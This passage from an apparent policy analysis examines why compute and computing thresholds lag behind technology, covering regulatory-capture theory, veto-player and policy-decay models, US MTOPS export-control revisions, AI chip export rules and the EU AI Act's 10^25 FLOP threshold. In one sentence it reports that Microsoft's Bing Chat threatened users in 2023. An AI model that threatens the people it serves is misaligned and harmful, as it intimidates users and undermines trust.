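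An industry often prefers a favorable rule to cash. By Stigler's figures, quotas on imported oil cost Americans at least $5 billion a year in higher prices, but a $2.5 billion subsidy would have been worth as much to the oil companies. He thought refiners preferred quotas because they would have had to share a subsidy with every new refiner.

Voters tolerate this because each of them loses little. Suppose a rule costs 100 million people $1 each and gives ten companies $10 million each. No voter gains from spending an evening studying the rule, but each company would gain from spending millions to defend it. A legislator who opposes the companies faces strong opposition from all ten and gets little support from anyone else.

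Truck weight limits are the closest of Stigler's cases to a compute threshold, because they are numbers set in law. By the early 1930s every US state limited how heavy a truck could be. Railroads were losing short-distance freight to trucks and wanted low limits, while farmers who owned trucks wanted high ones. Limits were higher where farms had more trucks, where railroads carried freight over longer distances and so competed less with trucks, and where more of the roads had a good surface. Together these three factors accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks, and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and therefore competed with the railroad.

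One of the three factors, road quality, is a good public reason for a weight limit, since heavy trucks damage weak surfaces. The limits therefore reflected engineering as well as lobbying. They also come from a single period, so they can't show whether lobbying made states slower to revise them. Stigler's other test, on when states began to license 11 occupations, gave weaker results. He reported that more than half of the estimated effects were not statistically significant.

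A fiftieth-anniversary essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the weaknesses of Stigler's article. Stigler did describe limits on what an industry can get. One is that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market, so the smallest oil refiners received import quotas equal to 11.4 percent of the oil they used, and the largest only 3.8 percent. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", although people now associate the article with that idea.

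The economist Sam Peltzman holds the milder view that a safety rule can do good overall and still protect large firms from competition, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). Proving that a new drug is safe and effective is expensive, and an established company can afford it more easily than a small one. The US banking reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but their cost drove many smaller banks out of business.

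### Who gains from a different threshold

AI developers don't all want the same compute threshold. If the EU raised its threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, a company whose largest model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train would no longer have to test and secure that model, while a company whose largest model took 5 × 10^26 still would. The first company therefore has more to gain from the change, and the second might even oppose it.

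Suppose the duties cost each developer $5 million a year. That is 0.01 percent of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion, and 10 percent for one that earns $50 million. The large company loses almost nothing by complying and gains if the cost holds back a rival, so it could also welcome a lower threshold that applied the duties to more small developers.

Large companies may not lobby for this. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues against a central AI regulator, observes that in recent decades technology companies have rarely sought rules to keep out competitors and have more often exploited existing rules. It predicts pressure from other groups whose incomes AI threatens, including lawyers, media companies and the healthcare industry. Some of these groups could gain from a lower threshold because it would burden more of their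 competitors.

A government with a national AI company would like a threshold just above that company's largest model. If that model was trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would exempt it and still cover the largest American models. The government could defend this threshold on technical grounds, and the defense might well be correct.

Safety advocates can benefit from leaving the threshold alone. Because training runs keep growing, 10^25 FLOP covers more models every year without a vote. Advocates may know that the number is out of date and misses small models with dangerous abilities, but still fear that reopening the rule would let opponents weaken the duties attached to it. The Digital Omnibus, which postpones duties, gives them some reason for that fear.

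### When the winners don't know who they are

People may also oppose a useful change because they don't know whether they would benefit from it. Fernandez and Rodrik (1991), in *Resistance to Reform*, showed that this can happen even if everyone is rational, risk-neutral, and aware of how many people will gain and lose.

Their numerical example also applies to a regulator who wants to replace a compute threshold with capability tests. Suppose the change would gain six developers $2 million each and lose four others $2 million each, for a net gain of $4 million. Four of the winners already know they would win. The other six developers know only that two of them would win and four would lose. Each of the six therefore expects to lose about $670,000, so all six oppose the change, even though it would benefit most of the ten.

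Uncertainty can also produce the opposite mistake, in which a majority supports a change that turns out to hurt them. But once the change takes effect, the losers find out who they are and can demand its repeal, whereas the people who would have gained from a good change never find out if the regulator doesn't make it. Fernandez and Rodrik therefore conclude that the uncertainty favors the status quo.

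They developed the argument to explain a pattern in trade policy. Authoritarian governments in Taiwan, South Korea, Chile and Turkey opened their economies to trade against the wishes of business, but businesses then became the policy's strongest defenders. A later comment under the same title, *Resistance to Reform* (2004), questions how readily voters would repeal a change. People move into the activities that a reform rewards, so they may vote to keep a reform that they would have rejected if they had known everything in advance.

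Developers don't vote on compute thresholds, but a minister may still count how many support or oppose a change. Uncertainty about who would benefit is a much greater obstacle to adopting a new metric than to changing a number. Each company knows roughly how much compute its models used, so it can tell whether a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would help it, but it can't know how its future models will score on a test that hasn't been written. Regulators should therefore find it easier to change the threshold than to replace compute with a better metric. Good tests are also technically difficult to build, so a regulator that keeps using compute may lack evidence for an alternative, political support for one, or both.

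### Vetoes and deliberate inaction

A third source of delay is the number of people who must agree to a change, whom political scientists, following George Tsebelis, call veto players. *Dynamic Policymaking with Decay* (Callander and Martin, 2016) describes the standard theory, in which a policy can't change while it lies between the positions of the most extreme veto players, because any move would make one of them worse off.

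Suppose the EU threshold were 3 × 10^25 FLOP, Parliament wanted 10^25 and the Council wanted 10^26. Parliament would object to an increase and the Council to a cut. If both wanted the threshold to follow the largest training runs, and so raised their preferred numbers five-fold a year, Parliament's number would pass 3 × 10^25 after about eight months, and both would then accept an increase. But if Parliament wanted the threshold to fall as algorithms improved, the two positions would move further apart every year and the threshold would not change, however easy the revision procedure was.

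Vetoes also let people change what a rule does without amending it. Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, calls this "drift". A policy drifts when its effects change although its text hardly does, usually because society has changed. Opponents of a program can then get much of what they want by blocking every update.

Hacker studied US social policy, where most programs had survived direct attacks but covered a shrinking share of the risks people faced. In the early 1990s, reformers tried to extend health coverage because employers were providing less of it, but businesses and conservatives defeated them. A list of changes to the law would omit this defeat, even though it left more people without protection. Blocking reform is also less visible than repealing a law, and harder to trace to a particular group.

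Hacker accepts that some drift is inadvertent, and he warns against assuming that a program should adjust automatically. To show that someone used drift deliberately, a researcher would need to find an attempted update and the people who stopped it.

Failing to update a compute threshold doesn't always favor industry. The minimum wage is a simpler case. When a law sets it in dollars, inflation reduces its real value, so employers gain from inaction and workers lose. A threshold set in FLOP also becomes outdated, but in two ways. As training runs grow, the duties reach companies that lawmakers may never have meant to regulate, which gives those companies a reason to seek a change. Better algorithms also allow developers to train capable models with less compute than the threshold, and these developers have a reason to oppose a revision that would cover them.

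### Bargaining over an outdated rule

Callander and Martin point out that the standard theory has difficulty explaining why Congress keeps legislating. Congress has enacted more than 20,000 statutes since 1789 and still passes several hundred in each two-year term, but it should have run out of things to legislate about if policies become fixed once they lie between the veto players' positions.

They answer that policies decay, meaning that everyone loses, whereas drift helps some people at the expense of others. When cars spread through American cities in the early 20th century, thousands of children died in traffic. Everybody agreed that the law had to change, but many different changes would have reduced the deaths, and the ones adopted favored drivers over pedestrians, who had less political power.

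The model has a proposer, who writes a new policy, and a voter, who can only accept it or keep the old one. Suppose the policy starts at the voter's preferred position, 0, and the proposer prefers position 1. Each year the old policy loses 0.25 units of value for both of them because the world has changed. The voter also loses x^2 units when the policy is at position x. After one year she would accept an updated policy at position 0.5, because she would lose the same 0.25 units by keeping the old one. She accepts an update every year, so the proposer can move the policy to the square root of 0.25t after t years, and reaches position 1 in the fourth year.

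The EU procedure for a delegated act has the same structure, with the Commission as the proposer. If Parliament and the Council both find the old number increasingly harmful, the Commission could combine a better number with something else it wants, such as its own choice of capability criteria. The longer the rule has been out of date, the more Parliament and the Council would accept.

In the basic version of the model, the two sides update the policy continuously, so it never falls behind. To explain why real policies do, Callander and Martin add obstacles, including a fixed cost for each proposal, which makes the proposer wait. If that cost is small, the pauses get longer as the policy approaches the proposer's favorite position, because the proposer has less left to gain. Revisions can therefore become rarer because the proposer has already got most of what it wanted, and a researcher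 could mistake this for a rise in the cost of making a proposal.

Updates can also stall when the voter knows how badly the policy is failing and the proposer doesn't. The proposer sometimes asks for too much, the voter refuses, and the policy stays in place and gets worse. Such refusals happen most often when the policy decays slowly, because a sudden crisis makes the voter willing to accept almost any remedy. The result is a long pause followed by a large change, which a fixed cost also produces.

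A voter may turn down an update that she prefers to the old policy. In another version of the model, one policy works much better than all the others but lies closer to the proposer's position. The voter rejects it because, if she accepted, the proposer would later use new decay to move the policy further in that direction. Both sides would do better with a permanent compromise, but a legislature can't bind its successors. Safety advocates who refuse to reopen a flawed threshold are reasoning the same way, and a promise to keep the duties the same might not reassure them.

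The model includes no lobbyists and does not assume that officials are corrupt. *Policy Decay and Political Competition* (Callander and Martin, 2024) extends it to rival parties. In that version, the majority party uses the need for action to get more of what it wants, and the minority party has a reason to obstruct.

### Procedures that politicians chose

Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast argued in 1987 that politicians use administrative procedures to control what agencies do. Their argument connects the explanation based on the cost of the procedure with the one based on the interests of the people involved.

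On one account, a coalition that has just passed a law can't supervise the agency that carries it out every day, and it may lose the next election. A future agency could then quietly undo the bargain behind the law. The coalition therefore requires steps such as public notice, comment and court review. These steps give its supporters early warning, so they have time to resist, and make any departure from the original bargain slow and expensive. They also bias policy toward the status quo, whatever it is.

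If that is right, part of the fixed cost K in the earlier threshold model results from a political decision. Stigler mentioned the same costs but treated them as a burden on industry. He cited an estimate that federal review, including its delays, raised the price of gas sold across state lines by 5 to 6 percent. Both views can be correct, because a slow procedure helps companies that like the current rule and hurts those that want a new one.

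Evidence is mixed on whether politicians can use procedures to make agencies favor chosen groups. When Medicare, the US health program for older people, changed how it paid doctors, the responsible agency gave more attention to comments from doctors who expected lower fees than to those from the doctors the reform was supposed to help. Procedures may slow an agency down without making it do what the politicians who imposed them wanted.

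The AI Act is hard to classify. Lawmakers gave the Commission the power to change the threshold, which suggests that they wanted it to move. But they kept a veto for Parliament and the Council, and they left changes to the duties to ordinary legislation. This is roughly the law one would expect from a coalition that trusted the Commission to change the threshold but not the duties.

The theory also complicates any comparison between easy and difficult procedures. If rules with difficult procedures change less often, the difficulty may be the reason, or politicians may have chosen difficult procedures for rules they never wanted to change. A better test would use a procedure that became easier for some reason unrelated to the rule.

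### Influence in AI policy

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) names several features of AI that make capture more likely: rapid innovation, companies that know far more than their regulators, and concentrated resources. Officials who recognize how little they know ask for expert help, and the dominant companies that supply it have their own interests.

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) examines regulatory capture in AI, and *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) looks at how evidence reaches regulators through public comments.

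Companies can lengthen the lag without lobbying, by withholding information. In early 2023, Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft corrected the problem but never published a report on the technical and organizational decisions behind it, according to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. Regulators therefore had little information for judging whether their tests would have caught such behavior.

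*Pitfalls* also describes a more deliberate tactic. In debates over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, industries funded biased science and insisted that governments needed more evidence before acting. Similar demands now appear in AI policy. Several members of Congress cited a lack of evidence in opposing SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom gave a similar reason for vetoing it. A partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, wrote that governments should keep to existing rules until they understand what risks AI adds to those of other computer systems.

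A 2024 article calling for evidence-based AI policy had 17 authors, five of whom had ties to companies that the article didn't list. The five included a vice president at Meta and founders of several AI and data companies. The authors later added a note that some of them had unlisted affiliations and that the views were their own, but the note didn't name the companies.

These examples show that companies have a motive and good access to the debate, but not that anyone changed a threshold, or left one unchanged, because of that access. *Pitfalls* warns that the people who ask for more evidence are diverse and often disagree with one another.

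### When industry is right

An argument can be right even if a company benefits from it. Erben and colleagues recommended a tenfold increase in the EU threshold on technical grounds, and a developer with a model at 2 × 10^25 FLOP would ask for the same increase to save money. If the Commission raised the threshold, either the technical case or the developer's request could explain the decision, and we couldn't tell which from the fact that the developer was satisfied.

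The same goes for requests to wait. As the earlier example of a risky revision showed, a regulator who expects to learn something important within a year can do better by waiting. One way to judge someone who asks for more evidence is whether they support rules that would produce it, such as reporting duties. *Pitfalls* recommends 15 policy goals of this kind. The article with the unlisted affiliations also does fairly well by that standard, since it asks for a model registry and incident reporting. However, it doesn't specify what regulators should do about either.

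Better evidence of capture would be a regulator treating similar arguments differently. Suppose its own staff found that the threshold was ten times too low in one year and ten times too high in another. If the regulator took months to raise the threshold, which relieves companies, but years to lower it, the difference would suggest capture. A researcher would still have to allow for the time that newly covered developers need to comply.

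Even this comparison can fail to reveal capture if the regulator's evidence comes from the industry. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were all among the 20 organizations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2023. An honest official who relies on such research could reach the conclusion companies prefer without being lobbied. Rules against lobbying would not address this problem, but independent testing would help.

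### What each explanation predicts

Long pauses and large changes are poor evidence for either side, because a fixed cost, a veto and hidden decay can all produce them. The direction of changes and the effect of making a procedure cheaper are more informative. The table separates capture by companies from bargaining among politicians, since a regulator can be deadlocked without serving anyone's interests. It assumes researchers have already allowed for differences in compliance costs.

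| | Fixed cost | Capture by companies | Vetoes and bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | When the gap does enough harm to justify the expense | Soon after influential companies start to lose from the old rule, and late if they gain from it | When every veto player prefers a change, often after an election or a crisis |
| Size | Large, closing most of the gap | Enough to relieve the influential companies, whatever the gap | As much as the most reluctant veto player will accept |
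| Direction | Whichever way the gap points | Mostly toward relief, or toward burdens on rivals | Toward the position of whoever drafts the proposal |
| If procedure becomes cheaper | More frequent and smaller changes in both directions | More changes that help influential companies, and few others | Little difference unless someone also loses a veto |

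## US export thresholds for computers and chips since 1994

The longest record of a government revising a computing threshold comes from US export controls. American companies need a license to sell powerful computers to certain countries, because they can help design nuclear weapons, break codes and direct military operations. Ordinary computers kept reaching the threshold as they got faster, so the government had to either raise it repeatedly or require licenses for routine sales.

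### MTOPS and the country tiers

From the early 1990s until 2006, the United States set the threshold in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). MTOPS measure a machine's speed, whereas a training-compute threshold counts total operations. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994) sets out the calculation in three steps. The exporter calculated each processor's arithmetic speed, adjusted it for the length of the numbers the processor handled, and combined the results for all the processors in the machine. The bureau, which ran the controls within the Commerce Department, became the Bureau of Industry and Security in 2002.

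In February 1994 the bureau raised the supercomputer threshold from 195 to 1,500 MTOPS. The US had wanted 2,000, but Japan, the other main manufacturer, would not go above 1,500. Ten years later, most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson 2006), a report for Congress.

A reform that President Clinton announced in October 1995, and that took effect in January 1996, divided the world into four tiers:

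- Tier 1, close allies such as Japan and most of Western Europe, needed no license.
- Tier 2, countries of minimal concern, needed one above 10,000 MTOPS.
- Tier 3, which included China, Russia, India and Israel, needed one above 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military buyers.
- Tier 4, which included Iran, Iraq and North Korea, could buy almost nothing.

The table lists the supercomputer definition and the Tier 3 license levels separately. Each date is the date of the president's announcement, except the 1994 date, which is the date of the rule.

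| Date | What the level applied to | Old level (MTOPS) | New level (MTOPS) | Jump | Months since last change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1994 | Definition of a supercomputer | 195 | 1,500 | 7.7-fold | – |
| October 1995 | Tier 3, civilian buyers | – | 7,000 | – | – |
| July 1999 | Tier 3, civilian buyers | 7,000 | 12,300 | 1.8-fold | 45 |
| February 2000 | Tier 3, civilian buyers | 12,300 | 20,000 | 1.6-fold | 7 |
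| August 2000 | Tier 3, civilian buyers | 20,000 | 28,000 | 1.4-fold | 6 |
| October 1995 | Tier 3, military buyers | – | 2,000 | – | – |
| July 1999 | Tier 3, military buyers | 2,000 | 6,500 | 3.3-fold | 45 |
| February 2000 | Tier 3, military buyers | 6,500 | 12,500 | 1.9-fold | 7 |
| August 2000 | Tier 3, military buyers | 12,500 | 28,000 | 2.2-fold | 6 |
| January 2001 | Tier 3, all buyers | 28,000 | 85,000 | 3.0-fold | 5 |
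| January 2002 | Tier 3, all buyers | 85,000 | 190,000 | 2.2-fold | 12 |

GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) describes a nearly thousandfold increase since 1993, but that figure appears to come from comparing the old definition of a supercomputer with the later Tier 3 level. Within Tier 3, the level rose 27-fold for civilian buyers and 95-fold for military buyers in a little over six years. The Tier 2 level rose from 10,000 to 45,000 in three steps before Clinton merged Tier 2 with Tier 1 in January 2001.

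### The 1998 act

At first the executive could change these levels on its own. Because the changes concerned military and foreign affairs, they needed no public comment and could take effect on publication. Congress, worried about weapons proliferation, made the procedure more burdensome in November 1997 with the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 1998. McLoughlin and Fergusson describe two cases from those years. Russia reportedly evaded the license rules to obtain 16 IBM computers for a nuclear weapons laboratory, and a Sun Microsystems computer turned up at a Chinese military research institute.

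The act required companies to notify the Commerce Department before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country, even if the sale needed no license. If Commerce, Defense, State or Energy objected within ten days, the company had to apply for one. The president could raise this notification level, but first had to send Congress a report on three matters:

- whether other countries could supply computers between the old and new levels;
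- every potential military use of those computers;
- how those uses would affect US national security.

The new notification level took effect 180 days after the report, but this wait did not apply to the license level. In August 1999, the license level for civilian buyers rose immediately to 12,300 MTOPS, while the notification level stayed at 2,000 until January 2000, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999). For almost six months, a company could sell a 10,000-MTOPS computer to a Chinese civilian buyer without a license but had to give notice of the sale first.

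Congress later shortened the wait to 60 days. McLoughlin and Fergusson date the change to October 2000. They describe it as a cut from 120 days, but the 120-day wait was for moving a country out of Tier 3, and it still applied in 2006, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) moved Bulgaria to Tier 1.

Two revisions that overlapped in early 2001 show the effect of cutting the waiting period from 180 days to 60. Clinton reported to Congress on the 28,000 level in August 2000, and it became the notification level 180 days later, on 26 February 2001. By then the bureau had published the rule for 85,000, which ended the notification duty for computers up to that level on 20 March, 60 days after publication, so the 28,000 level was in use for 22 days.

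### Why revisions became more frequent

The government went 45 months between its 1995 and 1999 announcements, then announced four more increases in the next 30 months. The changes became more frequent, and the first three for civilian buyers were all less than twofold. If the act had raised the fixed cost of a revision, the changes should have become rarer and larger instead.

The act may have added little work to each revision. The administration had committed in July 1999 to reviewing the levels every six months, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000), so the work became routine. The Defense Department also reused a 1998 study for its account of military uses in the 2000 reports because, its officials said, they lacked the resources for a new one.

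A waiting period also differs from a fixed cost. In the earlier model, a delay makes it worthwhile to revise somewhat more often, but that effect is much too small to explain a fall from 45 months to about six.

Faster progress in ordinary computers is a better explanation. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) describes how officials arrived at 28,000 MTOPS. The fastest mass-market processor in August 2000 ran at 3,000 to 4,000 MTOPS, and manufacturers expected one of 6,100 by the fall. They also expected an eight-processor machine of about 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available in early 2001, so officials set the level slightly above that. By then, an outdated threshold obstructed sales of common business machines as well as a few supercomputers. In the model, the same gap therefore does more harm each year, which justifies more frequent revisions even if each one costs more.

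However, the capture explanation also predicts that revisions will speed up when an old rule starts to cost influential companies money, so the frequency of revisions can't show which explanation is right. Their direction can't either, because computers only got faster, and a regulator with no interest in pleasing industry would also have raised the threshold every time.

If the fixed-cost explanation is right, the shorter wait should have led to smaller changes, because it made each revision less burdensome. But the next two changes were 3.0-fold and 2.2-fold, and the second came after a full year. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, since it rests on two revisions under two different presidents.

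### How well the government justified the increases

GAO reviewed the reports to Congress and repeatedly found them inadequate. The 1998 study listed 172 military applications that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, and 47 of them ran on machines between 20,000 and 28,000. The August 2000 decision removed the licensing requirement for civilian buyers of machines in that range. The president's report mentioned 22 applications and did not say how any of them would affect national security.

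GAO also called the whole control system ineffective, because buyers could link many small uncontrolled computers into a cluster. People had already used readily available parts to build clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new limit.

The increase to 190,000 MTOPS in January 2002 had an even weaker basis. In his report, the president said that servers approaching that speed, built with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors, would be widely available early that year, and he named ten manufacturers. When GAO contacted them, only Unisys was making such a server. Commerce had not formally studied foreign availability, and its officials said that industry had made its case informally. Senior officials also told GAO that the department lacked the resources for such studies.

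An August 2001 letter from the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, an industry group, had prompted the revision. One of the coalition's two chairmen was the director of government affairs at Unisys. The new level took effect in March 2002, seven months after the letter.

The executive branch defended the decision on different grounds. Commerce replied that the letter was not the only reason for the review. Most members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, 33 countries that coordinated export controls, wanted to abolish the controls on computers. Commerce also quoted GAO's own finding that clusters made the controls ineffective. The State Department accepted that the report had gaps but maintained that governments could no longer control high-performance computers. It said that weapons designers could do nearly all of their work on uncontrolled machines, only a little more slowly.

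GAO answered that the president's report had not used clustering to justify the increase. It also cited an October 2001 Defense Department study that found clusters did not match the overall performance of single large machines. Defense officials disagreed among themselves about this.

GAO's criticism of the analysis is convincing, but it doesn't prove that 190,000 MTOPS was the wrong threshold. By 2004, about 16 of the faster desktop computers had a combined speed of 190,000 MTOPS, although linking them would have wasted some of it. The industry's forecast seems to have had some basis, but it was premature.

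Even so, the episode is the best evidence in the MTOPS record of industry influence. Officials relied on unchecked forecasts from companies that would gain from a higher threshold. This could happen without any official wanting to favor industry, because the department had no staff for an independent study.

Other evidence makes capture less likely. Makers of chip-manufacturing equipment also argued that foreign rivals were selling to controlled countries, and Commerce rejected their case even when they supplied proof. In May 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 to keep the 1998 act's computer provisions, which industry disliked. The computer companies also had little immediate business at stake in 2002. Commerce had received only 16 license applications for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS in the previous year and approved all but one. But according to Defense officials,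 the companies saw China as an important long-term market.

### Replacing MTOPS

Replacing the metric took much longer than raising the threshold. A study for the Commerce and Defense departments concluded in 1995 that MTOPS had become a poor basis for export controls. GAO recommended finding a replacement in 2000. The US replaced MTOPS in April 2006, after raising the Tier 3 threshold five times.

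MTOPS treated ordinary and specialized processors too similarly. Vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, were better suited to some important military work. It also counted operations on short numbers, which ordinary processors had begun to perform in great quantities for video and sound. Counting these operations could double a machine's apparent capacity for scientific work.

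The new metric, adjusted peak performance, counts only operations on numbers of at least 64 bits. The exporter takes the machine's peak speed in teraflops (trillions of operations per second) and multiplies it by 0.9 if the machine uses vector processors and by 0.3 if it doesn't. The government set the license threshold at 0.75 weighted teraflops, which a vector machine reaches at a peak speed of about 0.83 teraflops and an ordinary one at 2.5.

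The delay had several causes. Engineers had proposed alternatives since at least 1999, from counting processors to measuring how fast data moved inside the machine. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, all of them were hard to define or required more confidential data from manufacturers. Commerce also argued in 2002 that the 1998 act required it to use MTOPS. The government eventually changed the metric by regulation after a report to Congress.

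Manufacturers also had conflicting interests. The State Department warned in 2002 that one proposed metric would favor some vendors over others. Raising the MTOPS level relieved some companies without adding duties for any exporter, but a new metric could burden a company whose machines had been exempt. The government avoided this in 2006 by choosing a level that covered no computer below the old limit of 190,000 MTOPS. It expected license applications to fall by about 90 percent, or six applications over six months.

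The change also required the bureau to convert or remove figures in about twenty places in the regulations. One figure exempted computers of up to 500 MTOPS from a notice to Congress. All controlled computers had been faster than that since 1998, but officials had repeatedly overlooked the figure. Smaller revisions also produced mistakes. Three weeks after the October 2000 rule, the Bureau of Export Administration (2000) had to correct the date on which Estonia changed tiers.

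### From international agreement to US rule

Part of the lag came after governments had agreed on a new threshold. Wassenaar decisions need the consent of every member, and each country then changes its own regulations. According to the Federal Register (2002), the US took 15 months to adopt the 28,000 MTOPS threshold that members had agreed on in December 2000.

| Wassenaar agreement | US rule | New control level | Delay |
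|---|---|---|---|
| December 2000 | March 2002 | 28,000 MTOPS | 15 months |
| December 2002 | December 2003 | 190,000 MTOPS | 12 months |
| December 2005 | April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops | 4 months |
| December 2009 | June 2011 | 1.5 weighted teraflops | 18 months |

The rule that changed the metric was one of the most complicated, but it had the shortest delay. The US had proposed the new metric and finished its technical assessment before the other countries agreed to it, so it had little left to decide.

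The early delays affected exporters less than the table suggests because US license exceptions let companies export certain controlled computers without applying for a license. Before the US adopted the 28,000 level, an exception covered sales of computers up to 85,000 MTOPS to Tier 3. The exception's limit rose to 190,000 in March 2002, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003) records that the formal control level rose to match it in December 2003. Exceptions let the US act without waiting for a consensus, but State Department officials warned that doing so could make later agreements harder to reach.

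### AI chips in 2022 and 2023

In October 2022 the US began to require licenses for exports of advanced AI chips to China. The main rule covered chips that had a performance score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The score is the number of trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The rule covered Nvidia's A100, which performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a score of 4,992, and exchanges data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

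About a month later, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which did arithmetic as fast as the A100 but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second. It later made a similar version of the faster H100, called the H800. Both chips were legal to export because they fell below one of the two limits.

The Commerce Department closed this gap in October 2023 by dropping the data-exchange limit and covering every data-center chip with a score of at least 4,800. It also added a limit on performance per square millimeter, so that companies couldn't avoid the rule by combining many small chips. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored about 2,370, just below another of the rule's thresholds, 2,400.

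The 2023 revision tightened the controls and hurt one of the most valuable US companies, so simple regulatory capture can't explain it. The revision came a year after the original rule, even though the A800 had exposed the problem within weeks. Commerce issued both rules without waiting for public comment, so most of the delay came from deciding on a better test.

Commerce also left the 4,800 limit unchanged as chips improved, seemingly on purpose. Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, had said in September 2022 that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the US needed as large a lead as possible. Officials had raised the MTOPS levels as the market advanced because they thought they couldn't control common machines, but a government that wants to hold a rival at a fixed level of technology has no reason to raise its threshold when better chips appear.

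### What carries over to training compute

The procedure in the 1998 act resembles the EU procedure for delegated acts, since in both the executive chooses a number and then has to wait before the number takes effect. The US experience suggests that a wait of two to six months need not prevent frequent revision. But Congress could stop an increase only by passing a law, whereas either the European Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act by objecting.

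Training-compute thresholds for AI have a weakness similar to that of MTOPS limits, which applied to one machine even though a buyer could combine several. A model can fall below a compute threshold even though its abilities may come partly from a larger model that it was distilled from. Changing the number solves neither problem, and the history of MTOPS shows that governments can keep adjusting a number for a decade after experts have told them that the metric is poor.

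The argument from foreign availability applies much less well to AI safety standards. An export control achieves little if the buyer can get the same computer elsewhere, so the spread of a technology is a reason to raise the threshold. A safety test can still be useful when many developers have similar models. If a dangerous ability spreads to smaller models, that may even be a reason to lower the threshold.

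Officials can also calculate a computer's speed from its design, but they need the developer's records to verify how much compute went into a model. Every change to the Tier 3 level was an increase, so no exporter needed time to prepare for new duties. We therefore can't infer from the MTOPS record how quickly a government would lower a compute threshold. The chip rule of October 2023 is a closer precedent, but it required companies to seek permission for certain sales, whereas newly covered AI developers would need to build testing and security programs.

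## AI compute thresholds in law since 2023

Governments first set compute thresholds for AI models in 2023 and have hardly changed them since. The EU has spent more than a year considering whether to raise its threshold of 10^25 FLOP. President Trump revoked the first American threshold, 10^26 FLOP, but California, New York and South Korea have since adopted the same number.

### How the EU threshold came under pressure

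The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no chapter on general-purpose models. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), Parliament and the Council added one during the negotiations. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy argued that developers of such models should follow codes of conduct instead of binding rules. Negotiators agreed in December to a compromise that put the heaviest duties only on models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. GPT-4, trained with about twice that much compute, was one of very few models known to exceed the threshold.

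The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP drew criticism before the duties tied to it began to apply on 2 August 2025. In February 2025, LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* said that more efficient training, distillation and reinforcement learning were undermining the threshold. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a paper in the German parliament's lobby register, asked the Commission to raise it to 10^26 FLOP, ideally before the duties began, arguing that 10^25 covered less capable models than lawmakers had intended.

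The same paper proposed that the Commission stop counting the computation used to generate synthetic data and let developers rely on capability tests as an optional alternative to the threshold. These changes would all have reduced developers' obligations, but the paper also argued that the Commission's draft guidelines could discourage safety training. Under the guidelines, a company that modified another developer's model had to add its own computation to the original total. If the original took 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, safety training that used another 2 × 10^23 would push the total over the threshold.

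France and Germany also wanted a higher threshold, to reduce the burden on local companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025), published by MLex, a news service that covers regulation. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who has warned of catastrophic risks, supported a revision too. They may not all have wanted a higher threshold, because someone who worries about small, capable models could want a lower one.

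The Commission planned to brief member states on an update in September 2025. The table shows what followed.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2023 | EU negotiators agree on 10^25 FLOP |
| July 2025 | The Commission plans to brief member states on an update at the AI Board, where they coordinate on the Act, on 18 September |
| August 2025 | Duties begin for models above the threshold |
| September 2025 | The Commission moves the AI Board meeting to 24 October |
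| October 2025 | The Commission's research service publishes the study that recommends 10^26 FLOP |
| November 2025 | The Commission proposes the Digital Omnibus |
| February 2026 | An internal list of the Commission's priorities for the year reportedly includes a review of the threshold |
| April 2026 | The Commission still hasn't committed to an update |
| July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus enters into force, and the threshold stays at 10^25 FLOP |
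| August 2026 | The Commission gains the power to enforce the duties |

The review may not have been near the top of the February list. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) includes it in a headline, but the first priority was procedural rules for enforcement. Bertuzzi's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026) summarizes the same internal document without mentioning the threshold.

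Two months later, the Commission had made no commitment despite requests from experts and governments, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). Tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 FLOP in the following months.

### The position in late 2026

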